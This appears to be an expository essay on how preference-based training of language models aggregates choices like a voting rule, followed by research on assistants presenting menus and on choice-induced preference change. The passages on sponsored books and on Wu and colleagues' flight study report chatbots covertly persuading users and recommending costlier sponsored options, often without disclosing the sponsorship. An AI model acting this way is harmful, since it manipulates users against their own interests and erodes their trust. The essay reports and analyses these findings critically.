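The preference matrix, P, records how often people prefer each response to each other one. The sampling distribution, μ, lists how often each response comes up. Multiplying P by μ gives each response's average win rate against opponents drawn from μ. The softmax function turns β times each win rate into probabilities, as the Bradley-Terry formula for longer menus does with scores. Training starts from the probabilities given by the reference model, π_ref, and keeps the model close to them. With a larger β, people's preferences move the model further from π_ref. The result, π*, is how often the trained model writes each response.

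Suppose draft A of the wedding message promises to pray for the couple. It is the favourite of 55% of people and the least favourite of the other 45%. Draft B is warm and secular, and draft C is a clumsy version of B. The preference matrix looks like this:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| B wins | 45% | 50% | 95% |
| C wins | 45% | 5% | 50% |

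The 50% entries are for a draft compared with itself. If all three drafts appear equally often in the comparisons, A's average win rate is 0.533, B's is 0.633 and C's is 0.333. B has the highest average because it beats C by such a wide margin, even though a majority prefers A to either of the others. If the reference model writes all three equally often and β is 10, the trained model will write B 71% of the time and A 26% of the time.

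Now suppose C comes up less often. Against A or B, A's win rate is 5 percentage points higher than B's. Against C, it is 40 points lower. If μ_C is the share of draws that produce C, A's lead over B is

0.05(1 - μ_C) - 0.40μ_C = 0.05 - 0.45μ_C

The trained model will therefore write A most often only if C comes up less than one time in nine. If C comes up 5% of the time and A and B come up equally often, the model will write A 55% of the time and B 41%.

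Either result is defensible, because most people like A best and B is a compromise that hardly anyone puts last. But the developer never chose between them, and the outcome depended instead on how often annotators saw a third draft that almost nobody wanted.

Chen and colleagues prove that for any fixed sampling distribution, there are preferences under which a response that beats every other one head to head doesn't rank first. The developer can make such a response rank first by sampling it most of the time, but that requires knowing in advance which response it is. With more responses that follow the same pattern as A, B and C, changing the sampling distribution can put the majority's favourite in any position except last.

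The sampling distribution doesn't change the ranking of responses if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that people's preference between two responses is at least as strong when they are further apart in the ranking. The Bradley-Terry model implies this. But under IPO, the sampling distribution still affects how much the trained model favours the top response. Suppose A, B and C have Bradley-Terry scores of 1, 0 and -3. With β at 10 and equal reference probabilities, the trained model writes A about five times as often as B if all three responses are sampled equally often, and about eight times as often if C is sampled only one time in ten. Showing annotators mostly good responses can therefore make the model's responses less varied.

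### The voting rule inside preference training

When every response comes up equally often, ranking by average win rate gives the same result as a voting rule called the Borda count, in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank below it. If 100 people voted on the three drafts, A would get 110 points, B 140 and C 50.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard reward models rank responses in the same way, given unlimited comparisons of pairs picked uniformly at random. For the three drafts, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores predict that people will pick B over A 61% of the time, but people actually do so 45% of the time.

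Siththaranjan and colleagues study hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Training on all the users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the few who need the money, but the pooled comparisons don't show how much more the grant matters to those few.

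The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. Of the 55 people who like A best, at least 50 prefer B to C. If 31 of them falsely said they preferred C, B would fall to 109 points and C would rise to 81, so A would win with 110. Paid annotators may not care enough to do this, but an organised group of volunteers might.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a result by Xiao and colleagues that seems to show the opposite. If a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF respects majorities. With one label per pair, a draft that wins both its comparisons comes first. However, these are majorities among the labels collected, which may differ from majorities in the population. If 55% of people prefer A to B and 55% prefer A to C, but different people judge the two comparisons, A would win both only about 30% of the time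 (0.55 × 0.55).

### Near-duplicates

Language models often write several versions of the same answer, and this alone can change how often each answer is sampled. Suppose a model produces five versions of A, five of B and one of C, and samples all eleven equally often. C then accounts for one draw in eleven, so A wins, though it would lose if there were one version of each.

In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate doesn't change the outcome. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) adapts this to training: adding a near-copy of a response should barely change any response's score. The paper proves that standard reward learning fails this test.

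The correction by Procaccia and colleagues gives less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. In their example, the space is a square, and responses at three of its corners have weights of 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. When they add a near-copy of the third response, the two versions have a combined weight of 42%, and the other weights fall to 34% and 24%. They prove that reward learning with these weights passes their test.

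Procaccia and colleagues tested standard training and their weighted version on descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The same model simulated three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, romance scored highest on the original data, but art scored highest after the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions. With the weights, the scores hardly changed. The experiment used only one prompt and no human annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is.

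The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity. If a measure places A, B and C equally far apart, C gets about a third of the weight no matter how rarely the model writes it, and B wins. The correction makes the outcome stable, but it doesn't show whether a bad draft that models seldom write should count that much. It also can't give any weight to a kind of response that is missing from the data.

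### Picks from longer menus

Near-duplicates cause bigger problems when annotators choose from more than two responses and the developer fits the version of the Bradley-Terry formula extended to larger sets. Xu and colleagues showed in 2023 that training this way can reward a model for writing responses most people don't want.

Suppose 60% of people want a warm refusal and 40% want a brief one, and the menu has two almost identical warm drafts and one brief draft. People who want warmth split evenly between the warm drafts, so each gets 30% of the picks and the brief draft gets 40%. The formula then scores the brief draft about 0.29 points higher than each warm one, and training makes brief refusals more common. Breaking up the menu into pairs afterwards doesn't help, because the brief draft still beats each warm one by 40 picks to 30. If the developer had offered only one draft of each kind,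 the warm one would have won by 60 to 40.

Xu and colleagues reproduced this failure with answers about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to write short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each menu had one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. When each menu had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it did worse than chance, because the 70% of picks that went to GPT-4 were split among three answers, about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer received 30%.

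Some training methods can fail even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning, for example, treats the logarithm of a message's probability as its score. Suppose there are 10 short messages and 100 long ones, and 60% of people prefer any short message to any long one. The method makes each short message 1.5 times as likely as each long one, but there are ten times as many long ones, so the model writes a short one only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long messages because there are more ways to word them.

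The failure with longer menus matters for any developer who trains on users' picks from three or four suggestions. It should be less severe when the suggestions are deliberately varied, because fewer of them draw picks from the same people.

### When the trained model writes the next options

Developers often repeat the process, with the newly trained model writing the next candidate responses. They may also update the reference model. Chen and colleagues describe such a loop with three settings:

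- α, from 0 to 1, is how closely the reference follows the latest model instead of staying with the original one
- λ, from 0 to 1, is the share of candidates that come from the latest model instead of a fixed source
- β, as before, is how strongly each round of training responds to people's preferences.

A modest preference between two drafts can grow over repeated training. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. A's average win rate is then 0.1 higher than B's, however often the model writes each one. If the original model writes both equally often and β is 10, one round of training raises A's share to 73%. When α is 1, each round starts from the previous round's result and multiplies A's odds by the same factor. A's share rises to 88%, 95% and 98%, and passes 99% in the fifth round, although 40% of people still prefer B. When α is 0.5, A's share levels off at 88%, and when α is 0, it stays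 at 73%.

Chen and colleagues prove that when preferences are strongly transitive and α is 1, the model ends up almost always writing the top response, an extreme outcome they call collapse. An α below 1 prevents complete collapse, but the model can still come close to it if βλ/(1 - α) is large. Collapse can happen even when people's preferences perfectly fit the standard Bradley-Terry formula, because that formula implies strong transitivity. When α is 1, starting from a more varied model or adding candidates from a varied outside source doesn't prevent collapse.

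The loop can behave differently when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose three equally large groups rank the drafts A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues use the same percentages to show that no set of scores can fit such preferences. Each draft would have to score 0.69 points higher than the next one in the cycle, so A would have to score higher than itself.

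If the model mostly writes A, C wins most comparisons, and training shifts the model towards C. B then wins most comparisons, and after that A does. Chen and colleagues prove that if the majority in each pair is 1/2 + a, a model that starts close to an even split will swing back and forth instead of settling when

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

With two-thirds majorities and α at 0.5, this happens when βλ is above 9. So β must exceed 9 if the latest model writes all the candidates, and 18 if it writes half of them.

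Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees the model will settle, whatever people's preferences are. If K is the number of possible responses, it is enough that

α + βλ(K - 1)/4 < 1

This condition is stricter than necessary. For the three drafts with α at 0.5, it requires βλ to be below 1, while a more precise version based on the actual preferences allows values up to about 3.5. With thousands of possible responses, the simple version would allow almost no learning from the model's own output. If most pairs are close to ties, a version that counts only the pairs without an even split is more useful.

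The researchers tested the theory on HelpSteer, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia in which people scored responses on several qualities. For each pair among four responses to a prompt, the researchers picked one quality at random and turned the difference in scores on it into a probability of preferring one response to the other. This gave 4,924 strongly transitive preference matrices and 118 with cycles. They ran the loop for 3,000 rounds on each matrix. Raising α or βλ made the model swing more, on average, when the matrix had cycles, and concentrated the model on fewer responses when there were no cycles.

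These runs applied the formula to tables of four responses, without retraining a language model. In a real model, making one answer more likely also changes how likely many others are, which the formula leaves out. Still, the settings correspond to real choices, since developers do train on current models' output and widely used open-source software can update the reference model. The cycles may come partly from judging different pairs by different qualities, so the experiment isn't good evidence of how often people's preferences are circular.

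### Choosing which pairs to compare

One remedy is to choose comparisons deliberately. Because human judgments cost more than generated responses, Han, Goyal and Ma propose generating many candidates and paying people to judge only the most informative pairs (*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, 2026). They estimate which comparisons would most improve the trained model and sample those more often.

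In simulations, learning was faster when the method chose the pairs than when pairs were drawn uniformly. Drawing responses as often as the reference model would write them worked poorly, and adding more comparisons hardly helped. In another experiment, a model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on half of a pool of 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic. GPT-4.1 judged the model better when the method had chosen that half than when the choice was arbitrary.

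Han and colleagues assume that the Bradley-Terry model is true, in which case choosing pairs of responses well gets the developer to the right scores with fewer judgments. If the assumption is false, the choice of pairs also affects which scores the developer gets, and the pairs that are most informative under Bradley-Terry may not give the fairest result.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study whether the choice of comparisons can prevent a more basic failure, in which a reward model gives the lower score to a response that everybody prefers. Earlier researchers had found that this can happen in models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model may be unable to fit every comparison, and those that are frequent or between very different responses have the most influence on its weights. Hollender and Kraiczy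 show that several more flexible kinds of reward model can fail in the same way. They prove that weighted-sum models respect unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features equally and the two responses always differ by the same amount. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, and even if they did, the scores could contradict consistent majorities.

### Changing the voting rule

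A developer can also replace each pair's percentages with its majority winner before fitting the scores, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes. This gives the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. A then comes first with two wins, however often C appears in the comparisons. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a related procedure for reward models that add up features, and proves that it respects both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities. But finding a majority takes several judgments of the same pair, and developers often collect only one before moving on to newly written responses.

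Another option is maximal lotteries, a rule that gives each response a probability rather than a score. It looks for a set of probabilities that no other set would beat on average in head-to-head votes. If one response beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%. In the circle of two-thirds majorities, each draft gets a third. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, a training method called Nash learning from human feedback has the same solution. The method treats training as a game in which the model has to do well against whatever response an opponent picks. The result therefore doesn't depend on how often each response came up for comparison, provided the developer has good estimates of people's preferences for every pair.

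For the wedding drafts, a maximal lottery would always choose A. The 45% of people who like that draft least would get it every time, whereas the Borda count would have given them B, their favourite. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proposes a variant that picks the lottery whose worst result in any group is as good as possible. If the groups were the people who like A best and the people who like it least, the variant would choose A half the time and B the other half. The developer would first have to decide which groups to count and know which group each annotator belongs to.

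## What happens when assistants offer menus

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to add a database to an app. Claude can pick a database itself, or it can pause and ask a multiple-choice question. Claude writes both the question and the answers. Developers can build this feature into their own software, where Claude can ask up to four questions at a time, with two to four options each, according to Anthropic's guide. Their software displays the options and returns the user's pick, but it can't add its own questions.

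According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), Claude could already ask questions in plain text, but answering them seemed to take users longer than necessary. A tool for asking questions made answering easier and helped ensure that users got several options. But the guide warns that Claude's options "won't always cover what users want" and advises developers to add an "Other" choice where users can type their own answer.

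Other assistants have similar tools. Google's *Ask User Tool*, which belongs to a version of Gemini for programmers, has the same limits on questions and options, but also lets the model ask for a typed answer or a yes or no. LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, states that multiple-choice questions always include "Other". OpenClaw's *Ask user*, the documentation for an agent that people message through apps such as Telegram, reserves questions for decisions that "genuinely belong to the user". The model still judges which decisions those are, and this gives it agenda power because users never see a menu for anything it settles by itself.

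Some tools also mark one answer as recommended. Microsoft's *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026), the release notes for the code editor VS Code, describes a question tool that highlights recommended answers "for quick decisions". Instructions for some other coding assistants tell the model to put its recommendation first and add "(Recommended)" to the label. One set of instructions tells the model to assume the recommended answer if the user skips the question, which makes that answer the default.

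A high acceptance rate for the option an assistant marks as recommended doesn't show how much the mark influences people. Suppose 80% of users accept the recommended option. If 75% of users would have picked it without the mark, the model has mostly predicted what they wanted. If only 40% would have, the mark accounts for half of the picks. A developer could find out which is true by leaving the mark off for a random group of users.

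### A chatbot with books to promote

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much the presentation of a menu matters. In the study, 2,012 American ebook readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The chatbot's search tool returned the five books that best matched a request, one of which was randomly selected to be sponsored. People who ignored the promotion would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

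The experiment had five versions, four of them using chat. In the plainest chat version, the model put sponsored books first but used the catalogue's own descriptions. In the other three, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. They added a warning and "Sponsored" labels to one of these, and told the model to hide its intentions in another. The detection score measures how accurately people named the sponsored books afterwards, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

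| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Order alone had little effect. Putting sponsored books first in the chat raised their share to about 7 percentage points above chance, which wasn't significantly different from their share on the search page. Persuasion added another 34 percentage points, leading almost half of the people who would otherwise have chosen a different book to choose a sponsored one. If sponsored and other books are treated as two options in the Bradley-Terry formula, coming first added about 0.4 to the sponsored option's score and persuasion added a further 1.5. Order might matter more in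 a long list, since people can easily look at all the books in a list of five.

The persuasive models praised sponsored books almost every time and often linked them to the reader's own tastes. They also made the alternatives look worse by adding caveats to them 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored books. Their descriptions of sponsored books were about 67 words longer on average. They rarely made outright false claims. A chatbot can make existing competitors look inferior through its descriptions, whereas a marketer using a decoy has to add a suitably inferior product to the menu.

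People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had cast doubt on the other books or described them flatly. Praise wasn't clearly related to their choices, perhaps because nearly every conversation contained it. Salvi and colleagues didn't assign these tactics at random, so readers who were easier to persuade may also have prompted the model to use more of them.

Only 22% of people in the ordinary persuasion version reported noticing any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. With the labels, the detection score was still only 35%. This may underestimate how many people saw the labels, because a person who reads "Sponsored" may not think of open promotion as bias.

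The share of people choosing sponsored books was 5.7 points lower with the labels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the margin of error ranges from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. The researchers ran the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, more than half of the people who had the warning and labels chose a sponsored book, so disclosure didn't eliminate the persuasion.

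The experiment varied order, description and disclosure, but it didn't preselect a book, add decoys or compare short menus with long ones. Research on other menus suggests preselecting a book would have a larger effect than adding a decoy. But a chatbot might change either effect by explaining why it recommends an option or what is wrong with a decoy.

### Keep the book or take a dollar

After choosing, each person could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, depending on the version, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had created genuine conviction, because people it had talked into a book were no more likely to give it up.

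But around two-thirds of people gave up their book for a dollar, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. Most of them evidently didn't care much about their choice, whether or not a chatbot had promoted it. The chatbot also offered books that matched the reader's request, so it may mostly have moved people between books they liked about equally. In that case, they would have kept the books at similar rates even if the persuasion had created no conviction.

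The researchers then told everyone about the sponsorship, named the sponsored books and let people change their minds. This is close to Christman's test of autonomy. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion version, which was roughly one in seven of those who had been keeping it. It fell by 3.2 points in the plain chat version and by an insignificant 1.2 points among people who had used the search page.

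These averages include people who had chosen books the chatbot wasn't promoting and so had less reason to reconsider. If everyone who changed their mind in the ordinary persuasion version had chosen a sponsored book, the fall among people who chose one would be about 8 points. The fall was just as large in the version with labels, although people in that version already knew the chatbot was promoting some books. They may have reacted to hearing they had taken part in a study of manipulation, rather than to any new fact about the book.

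Most people who had kept a book still kept it after learning how the chatbot had influenced their choice, so they may have endorsed that choice. However, their only alternative was a dollar. Letting them choose again from five neutral descriptions would have been a better test of whether the chatbot had led them away from a book they would have preferred.

### Whose side the assistant takes

Those chatbots had instructions to persuade people. In *Ads in AI Chatbots*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simply told 23 models, acting as booking assistants, that the company would like them to prioritise flights from sponsoring airlines, and left the decision to the model. When a simulated customer asked for a recommendation, the model could suggest a cheap flight or a similar one from a sponsor at nearly twice the price.

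Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. When a customer could afford only the cheap flight, the models still recommended the expensive one about a fifth of the time.

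Many models changed their recommendations when Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest or only in the company's. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to put the customer first. Without extended reasoning, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended that flight much less often, whichever side it was told to take. Newer versions of these models may behave differently, so a company that wants an impartial assistant has to test the model it uses.

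In another test, the customer asked for a flight with a particular airline, which wasn't a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast always mentioned a sponsored alternative. By Sugden's opportunity criterion, an extra flight on the menu is a benefit, but the customer needs to know what kind of option it is. When models added a sponsored flight, they failed to mention the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average, and left out the flight's price in 21%. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so an assistant can favour a sponsor without telling the customer anything untrue.

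The customers were simulated, and the conflicts of interest were unusually clear. Companies can also legitimately instruct their assistants, since a shop may reasonably want its assistant to suggest what the shop sells. It is more troubling that many models recommended a flight that cost the customer nearly twice as much when the company had only suggested it.

### Following suggestions in real conversations

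In Karnam and colleagues' logs, where no sponsor was involved, users followed about two in five of ChatGPT's attempts to steer the conversation. But the researchers counted any closing question or request for more information as an attempt to steer. If ChatGPT asks for a user's budget and she gives it, that counts as following, though she may only be helping it do what she wanted.

People followed at least one of ChatGPT's proposals in 42% of conversations in which they treated it as a companion, 34% of those in which it carried out tasks, and 25% of those in which it gave advice. People may be more willing to go along with a suggestion when they are chatting than when they have a specific question. The categories are rough because GPT-4o labelled the exchanges, and it got 75% of the steering labels right in a sample that people checked.

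The growing share of conversations in which users followed at least one proposal doesn't show that people became more compliant, because conversations with proposals grew longer after the release of GPT-4o and ChatGPT also began making more proposals. Longer conversations give people more chances to follow one. Users followed a proposal in 18.3% of all exchanges. If the chance were the same in every exchange, a conversation with two exchanges would have a 33% chance of including at least one followed proposal, and a conversation with four would have a 55% chance.

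### Helping people work out what they want

An assistant that minimizes its influence may leave people with a choice they don't understand. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that assistants should help people form preferences as well as ask about them. Their example is someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole. Lug depth affects which ground is safe to walk on, but she can't say what depth she wants until someone explains this.

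They borrow three categories from economics, which depend on what a person needs before she can form a preference:

- For a search feature, such as price or size, she only needs a question.
- For an experience feature, such as whether a film builds tension slowly, she needs to see examples.
- For a credence feature, such as whether a fabric is viscose or lyocell, she needs an explanation.

The categories depend on the person as well as the product. A tailor may have a firm opinion about lyocell, while another shopper may never have heard of it.

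Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline or material, people could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% used all three kinds of response. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Gender was the only feature for which everyone gave the same kind of response.

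The study supports the claim that questions alone aren't enough, but it is weaker evidence that people formed preferences they would keep. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference. Some participants may have answered because someone had just shown them pictures and asked again, much as people in surveys give opinions they don't have. Different pictures might also have led them to prefer something else.

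The researchers then built CoPref, a model of how users form preferences, and CoShop, a test of shopping assistants based on it. Each simulated user has a target, an item that a real person bought or rated highly, but at first she is aware of only a few of the features she wants. The assistant has up to five turns to talk with her. Questions can make her aware of her preferences about search features, but she needs examples for experience features and explanations for credence features. The assistant then recommends five items, and she picks one based only on the preferences she is aware of by then. The assistant succeeds if she picks the target.

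Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time on average when it had all the user's preferences from the start, but 27.6% of the time with the simulated novice. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% for clothes, films or books. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57% of the time when users could answer any question, but only 27.7% of the time when they also needed examples and explanations. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but rarely explained a technical feature without being asked.

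Users sometimes failed to pick the target even when the menu included it. When GPT-5.2 recommended clothes, its five suggestions included the target 65% of the time, but the user picked it only 56% of the time. In some cases, the model's report left out facts the user needed, and in others she hadn't learned enough about her preferences to tell the items apart. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones from the catalogue, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

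The 27.6% success rate counts only the cases where the assistant finds one particular item among tens of thousands. A real shopper would probably be happy with many of those items, so novices wouldn't necessarily regret the other 72.4% of their purchases. CoShop also makes some features harder to discuss than they are in real life. It treats waterproofing as an experience feature, so a simulated user can't say that she wants a waterproof coat until the assistant has shown her an example.

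Saracay and colleagues write of constructing preferences, but the target fixes their simulated user's preferences from the start. These are more like Simonson's dormant preferences, because examples and explanations can make her aware of them but never change them. Real people's preferences can change. In the experiment with sponsored books, fuller and more personal descriptions led people towards books that a computer had picked at random. An assistant that explains the advantages of lyocell may be giving a shopper information she needs or persuading her to buy a lyocell sweater.

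### Design choices and their costs

An assistant can limit its influence by asking an open question before showing any options. It could ask the woman declining the wedding invitation whether there is anything she particularly wants to tell her cousin. If she mentions praying for the couple, the idea didn't come from a draft. But the sweater study suggests that people often can't answer such questions without help, and Anthropic built its menus partly because plain questions took users too long. An assistant could ask one open question and then offer examples to anyone who isn't sure.

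*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that asks yes-or-no questions about a program's design before writing it, with arguments for both answers. Early users felt overwhelmed by too many questions at once and had to wait when there were too few, so the designers settled on five at a time. In a study with 14 programmers, people's understanding of the finished program matched the code more closely when they used this assistant than when they used an ordinary planning assistant.

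A box for typing an answer lets people reject the whole menu. It is easy to add, and what people type shows the developer which options were missing. But clicking is quicker than writing, so some people will settle for an option that is nearly right. The box also doesn't help people who don't know what to ask for, such as a hiker who has never heard of lug depth.

Developers can also vary the order of the options. If an assistant shuffles three drafts, each will come first about a third of the time, so over many choices no draft benefits more than the others from its position. This makes the record of users' picks more informative, but it doesn't protect the individual user, who still sees one draft first. It also makes a menu slower to use when the assistant has good reason to put one option at the top. A compromise would be to shuffle only the options the assistant considers about equally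 good.

Telling users what a menu leaves out lets them consider options that shuffling wouldn't reveal. Kasibatla and colleagues give the example of a programmer building a website for reviewing conference papers. An ordinary assistant might decide that reviewers can see authors' names and mention this in a long plan, which the programmer accepts without realising he had a choice. If the assistant asked him explicitly, he could choose to hide the names. Similarly, the assistant helping with the wedding message could say that its drafts are all polite and offer to write a blunter one.

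An assistant that describes the options it left out gives the user more to read, and it still has to select which ones to mention. It can't list an option it hasn't considered, and any bias towards certain options may also affect which omissions it discloses. A general warning, such as Claude Fable 5's mention of a conflict of interest, is easier to write but less useful. The assistant would help more by stating how it narrowed the options, for example by price or sponsor, and offering the full list.

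Because descriptions had a large effect in the book experiment, an assistant could also give the same facts about every option, at about the same length. This would make it harder to promote one product by neglecting the others. But it would make menus longer and duller, and if the rule were strict, the assistant couldn't warn people that one option is much worse than the rest. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals instead. The assistant could then keep giving its honest opinion, but outsiders would need access to the company's instructions to check that the separation was real.

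## Whether the influence outlasts the choice

Most of the ebook readers who kept a book after talking to a promotional chatbot still kept it when the researchers told them about the sponsorship. That doesn't show what they would look for the next time they wanted a book. A menu may affect only a single pick, or it may change what a person wants later. If the woman declining the wedding picks draft B because it happened to be there, she may never think of a spring dinner again, or she may come to see herself as someone who softens refusals and write the next one that way without help.

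### Liking something more after choosing it

The standard experiment on this question is the free-choice paradigm, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. As Izuma and Murayama (2013) describe it in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, people rate several items, such as posters or music albums, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The second time, they tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower.

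The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when what they do conflicts with what they like. Someone who has just given up a poster she liked can relieve the discomfort by deciding it wasn't so good. A rival explanation, self-perception, is that people work out what they like partly by noticing what they have chosen.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the experiment would give the same result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 out of 10 for half the posters and 8 for the other half, and never changes. Each of her ratings is one point too high or too low, at random. A poster she rates 7 is then equally likely to be a 6 she overrated or an 8 she underrated. An experimenter asks her to choose between two posters she rated 7, and she takes the one she truly likes better, if there is one.

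| True liking for the two posters | How often | Second rating of the chosen poster (average) | Second rating of the rejected poster (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 50% | 8 | 6 |
| 8 and 8 | 25% | 8 | 8 |
| 6 and 6 | 25% | 6 | 6 |
| All pairs | 100% | 7.5 | 6.5 |

She already liked the chosen poster more when she first rated the two, but only her choice and her second ratings showed it. This is why the chosen poster appears to have gained half a point and the rejected one to have lost half a point.

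Chen and Risen confirmed this by having some people rate the items twice before choosing. Between the first and second rounds, these people's ratings moved apart in favor of the items they later chose.

The effect is bigger after a hard choice between similar items than after an easy one, as dissonance theory predicts. The artefact would produce the same difference, so dissonance researchers can't use it to rule the artefact out. If a woman rates one poster 9 and another 3, her choice between them adds almost nothing to what the ratings already showed. When Izuma and Murayama simulated the experiment with fixed preferences, hard choices produced a clear spread and easy choices produced hardly any.

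### What remains after the correction

Researchers have since redesigned the experiment in several ways. One is to measure the spread among people who choose after both ratings, which can only be an artefact, and subtract it from the spread among people who choose between the ratings. Chen and Risen found no spread left after this subtraction in their first study. When they made the choice more important to participants, they found a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

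Another solution is to make people choose blindly. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations that flashed on a screen too briefly to read. The screen had shown meaningless strings of letters, so the choice couldn't reveal a preference. Afterwards, people still gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings didn't change.

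Izuma and Murayama pooled the first four studies that dealt with the problem and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of the traditional experiments. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign of publication bias.

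So choosing does seem to change preferences a little, though it may not do so in every setting. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment on risky decisions, with real incentives, in which choosing had no detectable effect. Most of the free-choice experiments used items that people had rated about equally, so they don't show whether choosing can make someone like what she used to dislike.

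### People misled about their own choices

Experimenters can produce much larger changes in preference by deceiving people about what they chose. When Wu showed annotators an answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, few objected, but he didn't test what they preferred afterwards. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) tested later preferences using faces.

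The study used the original choice blindness method with 40 people. Each participant explained their choices for six pairs of photographs of faces. For three of these pairs, selected at random, the experimenter had used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed about a third of the swaps, including cases where they mentioned something odd only at the end.

Everyone then chose from the same pairs again. People repeated their original choice 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time after a swap, and 44% if they hadn't noticed it. At the end they rated each face on its own. The face they had first chosen was ahead by 1.2 points out of 10 in the normal pairs and by 0.2 in the swapped ones. Because the swaps were random, the face a person ended up with didn't indicate which one she really preferred, so Chen and Risen's criticism doesn't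 apply. The effect of leading people to believe they had chosen one face rather than the other was 0.73 standard deviations.

Looking at a face for longer might have made it more attractive. In a second experiment, some people spent ten seconds knowingly holding a picture of the face they had rejected, and they repeated their original choice 78% of the time. Those whom the experimenters had deceived repeated it 62% of the time, so falsely believing they had chosen the face had an effect beyond that of the extra viewing.

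Johansson and colleagues think their results are a problem for the idea of fixed underlying preferences. A card trick could reverse preferences that the 93% consistency suggested were firm. But some of that consistency may come from people remembering their earlier answers, as with any repeated question.

The faces experiment took place in a single session, but *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested for effects up to a week later. In two experiments with 140 and 232 people, mostly young adults in Sweden, participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. The tablet secretly moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. An experimenter then went over those two answers and two unaltered ones with them. Participants corrected about half of the altered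 answers.

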